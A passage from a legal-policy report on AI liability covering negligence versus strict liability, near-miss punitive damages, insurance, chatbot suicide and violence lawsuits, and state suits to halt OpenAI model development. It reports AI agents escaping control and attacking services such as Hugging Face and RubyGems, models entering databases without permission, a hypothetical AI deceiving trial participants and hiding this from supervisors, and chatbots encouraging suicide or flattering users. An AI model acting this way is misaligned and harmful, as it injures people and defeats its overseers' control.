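A jury that followed this approach could get both versions of the example right. In the first, withholding the model would give up $3 million of profit and avoid $5 million of expected harm, so releasing it would be negligent. In the second, which adds $4 million of outside benefits, withholding it would give up $7 million, so releasing it would be reasonable. But the jury would have to estimate the benefits of an entire model, which strict liability would not require. This is partly why Weil thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply.

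### Tigers, dynamite and software flaws

American law already imposes strict liability on activities it considers abnormally dangerous. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and would treat frontier AI in much the same way. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a court could conceivably agree, since few firms train frontier models and the risks might be unusually large. But they warn that courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and usually do not apply strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession.

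Ramakrishnan expects the argument to become harder as more developers build powerful models, because courts are reluctant to call a common activity abnormally dangerous. He also doubts that anyone can clearly define which capabilities should count. A model that finds software flaws can help people exploit them or repair them, and releasing it may do more good than harm once attackers have similar models. To decide whether such a capability is too dangerous, a court would have to weigh risks against benefits, as it would under negligence.

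Courts could apply different liability rules to different AI harms. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) propose this in *Untangling AI Liability*, though they consider it a critical question whether tort law can handle such variety within what looks like one subject.

### Proving fault

Negligence liability gives a developer little reason to take care if victims cannot prove that it was careless. The developer has the test records and most of the expertise. Ramakrishnan observes that many outside experts used to work for the frontier developers, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study the models.

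His remedy is a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". A plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury, and win, without other evidence that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts already allow a similar inference of negligence from accidents that do not ordinarily happen without it.

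A court could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it, or as behaviour that violates clear expectations of safety. Encouraging a user's suicide would count under either definition. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis probably would not, so strict liability for malfunctions alone should discourage useful medical models less than strict liability for every error would. But plaintiffs who did not have to prove carelessness would have less reason to search for internal documents, and the publicity from those documents can deter a company more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs would keep searching, because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages, and the first suits over chatbots already make detailed allegations about rushed testing.

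The plaintiff must also show that the carelessness caused the injury. If a developer skipped a test, that means showing that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it. Weil sees this as another reason for strict liability, given how opaque the models are. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement. In 1998, for instance, a federal appeals court ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

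Under present law, a developer owes no damages for some injuries, however careless it was. Negligence law seldom covers purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a malfunctioning AI sales agent may have no claim against the agent's developer. Tort law also offers no remedy when a model repeatedly enters a company's database without doing tangible damage, even if the company spends heavily on protecting itself. Much of what Google described in its May incidents was of this kind. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release models that do what the law forbids people to do.

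### Harm larger than the firm

Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the developer ought to take a precaution that costs $300 million and removes the risk. But a developer worth $100 billion cannot pay more than that in damages. It expects to pay only $100 million, so it refuses to spend $300 million on the precaution. Only a developer worth more than $300 billion would accept it.

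A leading developer may well be worth more than that. Before Anthropic listed its shares, investors expected it to be worth over $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But victims could not count on collecting that much, because a company's market value consists largely of expected profits, which would shrink if its model had just caused a catastrophe.

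Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a developer might not be able to pay. Under strict liability, a developer that could already lose everything has no reason to make a catastrophe smaller. Under negligence, the extra care might persuade a jury to clear it completely. In one of his examples, a developer with assets of $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. His figures imply the following:

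| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m |

The comprehensive programme is best for the public, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced programme if it expects a jury to accept that as reasonable care, because paying $50 million and owing no damages is cheaper than the $60 million it expects the basic programme to cost in total. If it expects the jury to require the comprehensive programme, it chooses the basic one again, since $60 million is less than $200 million. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability only if the developer can satisfy the jury for less than it stands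 to lose. It does not help in the trillion-dollar example, where the precaution costs $300 million and the developer has only $100 million at stake under either rule.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil believes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Because courts could not collect damages after such a catastrophe, he proposes that they award punitive damages earlier, in cases where a model did limited harm but might have done far more.

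In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, hides this from its supervisors, and injures 100 participants. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add that sum as punitive damages, giving each participant another $20 million.

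The developer will weigh the full $2 billion before deploying only if it is sure that a near miss will happen and reach court. If only one such deployment in ten led to an award, the developer would expect to pay $200 million on average, and courts would have to multiply the award by ten to restore the incentive. Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely.

A developer might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. In a discussion on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this could happen. He proposed making the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that developers would pay most for the kinds of accident whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. A jury would find that correlation hard to judge. Weil replies to such worries that any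 policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how a particular system failed, whereas a regulator must guess beforehand.

Punitive damages for AI accidents face considerable legal obstacles. They normally require malice or recklessness, which few victims could prove. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. But the award in his example is 200 times the ordinary damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Because that limit comes from the Constitution, a legislature cannot repeal it by passing a law.

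### Reasons not to look, and reasons to gamble

Liability can also make a developer less willing to find out what its models do. A test that reveals a danger may later help a plaintiff prove what caused an injury. It also shows that the developer knew of the danger, which makes punitive damages possible. A developer can cite its tests as evidence of care, but its lawyers may still prefer to have fewer records. Ramakrishnan finds this especially troubling for frontier AI, because society depends on developers to discover most of the risks.

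When a developer releases a model as a downloadable file, the victims of a cyberattack may be unable to show that the attackers used it, whereas a model on the developer's own servers can leave a record. Both negligence and strict liability therefore give the developer a reason to choose the downloadable release, which is more dangerous. Strict liability does not remove this incentive and could strengthen it, because under negligence a jury may hold the choice of release against the developer.

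Liability can also make a developer more reckless once it expects to be ruined. Suppose that a developer with $10 billion has caused an accident and expects to owe $15 billion when the case ends, leaving its shareholders with nothing. A rushed new model has a 10% chance of earning $20 billion and a 90% chance of causing another $5 billion of harm. The gamble loses $2.5 billion on average once the harm to others is included, but the shareholders gain $1.5 billion on average, because they keep $15 billion if it succeeds and lose nothing more if it fails. Ramakrishnan borrows the term "gamble for resurrection" for this behaviour. The developer could have time to try it, since tort cases often take years. A negligence rule may restrain the developer a little, because recklessness after the accident could turn the jury against it.

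Ramakrishnan suggests four changes that legislatures could make:

- A developer that loses a case would owe extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the harm.
- It would also owe extra if it had not employed competent, independent investigators to look for that kind of risk.
- After a catastrophe, the directors and officers of a developer that had employed no such investigators would be personally liable.
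- Extra damages, penalties or personal liability would follow a catastrophe if a comparable developer had used a precaution that this one had not, and that precaution would plausibly have prevented the harm.

The first two make it costly for a developer not to know the risks of its systems. Personal liability applies to people who could otherwise avoid paying if their company went bankrupt, although their own wealth would cover little of a trillion-dollar loss. The last could change how developers compete, because one careful developer's safeguard would become a benchmark for the others.

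Ramakrishnan doubts that these repairs would be enough. In a 2024 newspaper article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. Now that they are emerging, he wants regulation as well.

### Insurance

Under Weil's plan for compulsory insurance, the required coverage would rise with the dangerous capabilities of a developer's models. A developer that could not find an affordable policy or raise enough capital to self-insure could not deploy its model. Developers would therefore start paying for the risk at deployment instead of after an accident, and insurers would have their own reasons to be cautious.

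In the trillion-dollar example, an insurer covering the first $200 billion of harm would have to charge at least $200 million. The developer also expects to lose $100 million of its own, so the risk now costs it $300 million, the same as the precaution. If the insurer covered any more, the developer would take the precaution. This works only if the insurer can verify the precaution and lower the premium accordingly, and if the developer cannot meet the insurance requirement through an insurance subsidiary with no money beyond the developer's own.

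Cover on that scale does not exist. The Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million, one four-thousandth of the $200 billion. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the newspaper that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but cannot find it. In October 2025 Semafor put OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks at no more than $300 million, a figure it noted was disputed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI* reported that OpenAI was then considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. Such self-insurance helps pay ordinary claims, but it does not increase the total the company can lose.

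When Anthropic registered to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so this is not a forecast. But Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance had already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

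EconoFact explains that insurers lack reliable data on past AI losses and fear very large losses. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, they also cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist, so they cannot easily reward careful customers. Many are withdrawing coverage, and by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The AI insurance market may grow as the cyber insurance market did, but that took about 20 years, and CSIS notes that cyber insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security.

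The nuclear industry faced a similar shortage in the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the operators of large reactors to buy $60 million of private insurance, added up to $500 million of government cover, and capped their liability at the total. Since 1975, all operators have had to contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds its insurance, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety.

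Weil rejects this model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can order the precautions that a capped operator would otherwise neglect, but that nobody could write such rules for arbitrarily capable AI systems. A cap would also weaken the incentive where it is most needed. If the law limited liability to $10 billion, the developer in the trillion-dollar example would expect to pay only $10 million for a risk that costs the public $1 billion. The Hindustan Times reported that some industry officials already want the US government to provide a liability backstop for AI. A backstop could ensure that victims received some compensation, but unless the government charged careless developers more for it, taxpayers would bear the risk and developers would have little reason to reduce it.

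## What lawsuits over chatbot deaths and violence have changed

Most current injury suits against AI developers concern chatbot conversations rather than cyberattacks or pathogens. Families allege that chatbots encouraged users to kill themselves or other people. These claims are easier to bring than many others about AI because the victim is known and the company usually has a record of the messages. So far they have led to preliminary rulings and settlements, but apparently no verdict against an AI developer.

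### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. According to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, this was the first case to allege bodily injury from interacting with an AI chatbot. Character Technologies was not a frontier developer, but OpenAI now faces similar claims and has raised some of the same defences.

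Garcia claimed product liability, negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025). The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. On 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the claims proceed.

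The defendants had argued that product liability did not apply because a chatbot is a service. Conway rejected this because Garcia was complaining about features of the app, such as its lack of age checks and reporting tools, not the ideas in its messages. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question is still open. The ruling covered only claims about the app's features, and no jury had yet heard evidence about how those features worked.

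Character Technologies also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also kept Google and the founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, considers the decision about the founders especially notable because it could expose other founders to liability if they are personally involved in a harmful product.

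In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it. A developer estimating its expected damages could learn from Garcia that such a suit may survive a motion to dismiss, but not how much it would owe if it lost the suit.

### Raine and the coordinated California cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself the following April. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions, and that OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

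Seven more suits followed in California that November, and the lawyers who brought them asked for one judge to handle them and Raine. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the request, which OpenAI had supported and the Raine family had opposed, and coordinated twelve cases. Coordination saves the court from deciding the same questions twelve times, but it can delay the family that sued first, because the order paused all twelve cases until a trial judge was assigned.

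*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the judge was only beginning to plan the litigation in July and that it could last for years. Plaintiffs had filed about two dozen suits by then, and their lawyers expected at least 50. More suits followed in October. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, from November, treats OpenAI's liability as an open question, and none of the coordinated cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December.

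### What a plaintiff must prove

A plaintiff suing for negligence must show that the developer owed the victim a duty of care, was careless, and caused the harm. In a product liability claim, the plaintiff must show a defect instead of carelessness. Language models complicate each of these requirements.

A developer's duty is hardest to establish when a user attacks someone else. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for gun violence, and the company closed it. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about, and in February 2026 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Seven families sued in April. Another 30 complaints followed in September, according to WYSO's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to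 alert the police and that its public relations executives overruled them. OpenAI says public relations played no part in the decision.

Since 1976, California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. In November, OpenAI told the federal court that it should not be held to the same standard (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A chatbot company has far more users than a therapist has patients, and a broad duty to warn could lead it to report many harmless people. The plaintiffs can make a narrower case, because they allege that employees had read these particular conversations and judged the threat credible.

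Another problem is proving that a chatbot is defective. The Raine family argues that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Many courts also ask whether the maker could have used a safer design. An engineer can point to the part of a brake that failed, but nobody at OpenAI wrote the sentence ChatGPT sent to a particular user, and often nobody can say exactly why the model produced it.

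Plaintiffs therefore concentrate on choices that people at the company did make. In asking to have the cases coordinated, their lawyers listed a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, and a tendency to agree with users (sycophancy) and prolong conversations. OpenAI could have built each of these differently. But the plaintiffs may first have to win the argument that Garcia left unsettled, since OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service". Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would spare them some of this work.

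Some plaintiffs rely on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the eight cases in the original request cite California's crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Because the crime requires deliberate action, these plaintiffs would have to persuade a court either that a model can act deliberately or that someone at OpenAI did.

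Causation may be the hardest element to prove in the suicide cases. In its response to the Raine family, OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that he first had suicidal thoughts at 11, that people he turned to for help had ignored him, and that a higher dose of his medication had made him worse. It also blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, since the terms of use forbid asking for advice about suicide, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. In California, the family would generally have to prove only that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in Adam's death, not that ChatGPT was the only cause. But a jury would still have to consider what Adam would have done if the chatbot had answered differently.

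Other cases vary widely on this point. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes Mathias Habib, who died at 15, as having no history of mental illness, and says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If a jury accepts that, OpenAI will have fewer alternative explanations to offer. James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence, according to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. He may therefore have to prove that there was a plot before he can prove ChatGPT's part in it.

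The same conversations can also raise different causation questions for different deaths. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the federal suit as a duplicate. He refused in April 2026, reasoning that ChatGPT might have contributed to the murder and the suicide in different ways, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

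### Section 230 and the autonomy defence

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most liability for what other people post on them. For years, social networks used it to defeat many lawsuits. It fits chatbots such as ChatGPT badly because they compose their own replies, and the law does not protect a company for content it helped to create. A developer could argue that a model only reworks material from its users and the internet. The National Law Review describes a Section 230 defence as highly unlikely to succeed, although the appeals courts have not settled the matter.

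Plaintiffs have got around Section 230, even where other people wrote the posts, by suing over a platform's design. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge let the verdict stand on 9 June 2026, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content on the platform. The judge rejected the companies' free speech defence for a similar reason. Meta expects an appeals court to reverse the ruling.

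Design may be harder to separate from content in a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly a design feature. Sycophancy is one too, but a jury can see it only in the model's words, so OpenAI can argue that the claim is really about speech. Even if Section 230 does not protect developers, the First Amendment may therefore give them some of the same protection.

Since 1 January 2026, California law has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A developer therefore cannot escape liability on the ground that no human chose the model's words. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim, and the developer can still dispute causation, argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. OpenAI can therefore keep arguing that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT.

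### The safeguards that followed

Both companies added protections for young users after families sued them, but other pressures were growing at the same time.

| Date | New safeguard | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line and promises stricter limits for minors | Garcia sues the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate, more restricted model for under-18s | Two Texas families sue the same week |
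| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raine family sues in August; federal regulators open an inquiry and senators hold a hearing in September |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | California enacts a law on companion chatbots and senators propose banning them for minors, both in October |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating which users are under 18 and restricting what they see | California's law takes effect |

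The best evidence that lawsuits mattered comes from 2024, when Character.AI acted within days of each suit and no law aimed at companion chatbots was close to passing. But the suits also brought heavy press coverage, and the company may have been responding to that. Character.AI is also unlikely to have designed a new model for teenagers in a few days, so the December suit probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision to build the model.

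The same is true of OpenAI's parental controls, which it promised on the day the Raine family sued. Thubron credits the suit with several changes, including a rule that ChatGPT may not discuss suicide with users under 18. But OpenAI relaxed some of its mental health restrictions a month later, while the case was still pending, so fear of a verdict was evidently not enough to keep them all in place.

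By late 2025, the effect of the lawsuits is very hard to separate from that of other pressures. When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. This is weak evidence that the suits were unimportant, because a company has good reason not to credit a lawsuit it is still fighting. The suits also contributed to the other pressures, since Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified at the Senate hearing. Meta, however, announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025 after a news investigation and a Senate inquiry, apparently without facing a suit over a chatbot death. Publicity and the threat of legislation can evidently produce similar safeguards without such a suit.

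The suits probably brought some of these changes forward, but there is little sign that expected damages drove them, as liability theory predicts they would. The changes also match the political concern about children better than the plaintiffs' cases. Of the five people whose deaths featured in the original request for coordination, three were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, whom parental controls would not have protected.

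### An order to lock one account

In Doe v. OpenAI, a woman suing as Jane Doe obtained a safeguard from a judge within days. She alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her and to encode a death threat. According to her complaint, OpenAI's systems had shut down his account in August 2025 for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", but an employee restored it the next day. He was arrested in January 2026 and found incompetent to stand trial. In April, a court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility.

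OpenAI suspended the account on 8 April, and Doe sued the next day. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order's main effect was to prevent OpenAI from reversing its decision again before the hearing. It did not require any changes to ChatGPT's design.

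The law professor Eugene Volokh objected to the order on free speech grounds in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*. OpenAI may close an account whenever it likes, he argued, but when a judge orders the closure, the government is restricting what the user can say and read. This user was not a party to the case and had no chance to defend his rights. OpenAI cited a 2017 Supreme Court decision that struck down a state law barring sex offenders from social media.

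Volokh accepts that an emergency order might be justified, especially if a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously ill. But he gives an example of what can go wrong when a judge hears only one side. Doe's lawyers had quoted a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as evidence of violent planning. Based on the exhibits, Volokh thought the man was more likely writing about sleep apnoea in pregnancy.

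### Evidence and settlements

The public can also learn from lawsuits before anyone wins. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had fought to keep secret. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Outsiders will be able to judge how ChatGPT responded even if the claims fail.

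Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI revealed much more about the company, though it decided much less. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying its non-profit mission. He wanted them removed and more than $100 billion paid to OpenAI's non-profit arm. Pretrial court filings revealed parts of Brockman's private journal and testimony about a memo in which OpenAI's former chief scientist questioned Altman's honesty. Two weeks of trial testimony then gave a rare view inside the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

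On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal. Time limits are less of a threat to the families in the chatbot cases, most of whom sued within months of a death. These limits could matter more to people who learn only years later that an AI system contributed to their injury.

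Most civil cases end in a settlement, which, unlike a damages award, can include terms on how a product will work. If a judge makes the agreement a court order, breaking it can lead to penalties for contempt. In August 2026 Meta negotiated a settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of social media. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) suggests that this encouraged the eight states that sued OpenAI in October, since many of their allegations resemble those against Meta, including building products that make users dependent and collecting children's data without proper consent. However, any terms OpenAI accepted would bind only OpenAI, so competing chatbots could keep features that OpenAI had agreed to remove.

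## Asking a court to halt the development of new models

Some plaintiffs have asked judges to keep a developer's products off the market, or to stop it from building new models, until someone shows that they are safe. No American court appears to have granted such an order against a frontier developer. The fullest explanation of a refusal comes from a case in Hawaii.

### Hunt v. OpenAI

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, spent two years trying to persuade state legislators to create an Office of AI Safety. In May 2025 he sued OpenAI in federal court, representing himself. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he explained that he wanted OpenAI to stop offering its products in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures that it had itself endorsed, such as devoting 20% of its resources to safety research. His claims included public nuisance, defective design and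 failure to warn.

In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit that September for lack of standing. The Constitution allows federal courts to decide only real "cases" and "controversies", so a plaintiff must show that they have suffered or will imminently suffer a concrete, personal injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a ruling would probably remedy it.

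Hunt had not shown an injury. When a plaintiff wants protection from future harm, the harm must be "certainly impending", and Otake noted that Hunt's allegations repeatedly used the words "could", "may" and "potential". Hunt alleged, for example, that Hawaii's professional jobs could face disruption and that AI systems may misrepresent Hawaiian culture. Otake found these harms too speculative and too vague. Read strictly, this test excludes most arguments about catastrophic risk, because a 5% chance of disaster is not certainly impending, however severe the disaster.

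Hunt also had no personal stake. He had not explained how AI would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii, and relied instead on his expertise and years of advocacy. He cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions that he believed made these sufficient. Otake answered that federal courts apply a stricter test, under which expertise does not count. Federal courts sometimes accept an injury that many people share, but it has to be concrete.

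The order Hunt wanted also would not have solved the problem, because other companies with comparable AI systems could have kept operating in Hawaii. Hunt pointed to a 2007 decision in which the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, even though nobody knew how much such rules would reduce warming. Otake distinguished that case because Congress had authorised such challenges, while no statute authorised Hunt's.

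OpenAI also argued that AI regulation is a "political question" that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president. Hunt replied that states may regulate AI, since the US Senate had just removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Otake did not decide the issue, because the lack of standing was reason enough to dismiss the case.

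The judge gave Hunt three weeks to try again. He filed an amended complaint and renewed his request for an immediate order, and on 9 October the judge told OpenAI to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). OpenAI responded that Hunt still had only fears about the future, and that excluding one company from one state would not relieve them, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

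Otake quoted Cousart v. OpenAI, a May 2024 ruling in which a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a proposed class action over the training of AI. The judge accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society, but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". According to Law360's *Judge Faults Lengthy ChatGPT Complaint As Akin To Town Hall Fodder* (2024), their complaint included claims under California's unfair competition law, the statute the nonprofits now rely on.

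Requests for a halt predate both rulings. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reported that plaintiffs in another proposed class action asked in June 2023 for a temporary freeze on the development of OpenAI's products until, among other things, an independent council could approve their uses. Plaintiffs could say little then about models that had escaped anyone's control, but by September 2026 they had a long list of incidents to cite.

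### Florida's motion

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a state court on 1 June 2026. He brought claims under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and common law, including negligence and public nuisance. The complaint was mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. The state sought penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and an end to the collection of young children's data.

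On 28 September he asked the judge for a temporary injunction that went much further. It would bar OpenAI from developing "any artificial intelligence models without independent third-party guardrails and approval", in the wording of WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. The proposed order would also require OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, warn users of its risks at every login and prevent the chatbot from using first-person language, according to WPTV (2026).

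In its new request, Florida cites the attack on Hugging Face and a May attack on RubyGems, a service for software developers. It took months for anyone to trace the RubyGems attack to OpenAI's agents. Florida also cites a June breach of an Australian government website that held private health information. OpenAI learned of that breach in August and reported it on 10 September through a routine disclosure inbox.

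OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had further safeguards in place. It also offered to work with the states on rules for the whole industry instead of one company. As in its argument about redress in Hunt, OpenAI objected that its rivals would carry on.

The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to the Hindustan Times. A dispute over which court should hear the case had already taken about ten weeks, without deciding anything about OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI moved the case to federal court on 2 July because one of the state's claims refers to a federal law on children's privacy. Florida replied that it was suing only under Florida law, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026). By 10 September Judge Cannon had sent the case back to state court,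 according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026).

### The eight states and California

After the Hugging Face attack, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI's inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products posed an imminent risk. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued the company, each in their own state's courts. Six of the eight had signed the letter. The eight states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints.

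Most of the states' allegations concern children and misleading claims about safety. The states rely on their consumer protection laws and on public nuisance. Nebraska, for example, uses its Consumer Protection Act and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Iowa adds a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want an order that bars OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values.

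OpenAI called its protections for young users industry-leading and again asked for rules that cover every company, according to Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. None of the eight courts appears to have ruled on the request to halt development of new models by early December.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, mainly over how the company tests its models. He alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing and that it has obstructed his investigation. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI company had found.

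### The nonprofits' suit

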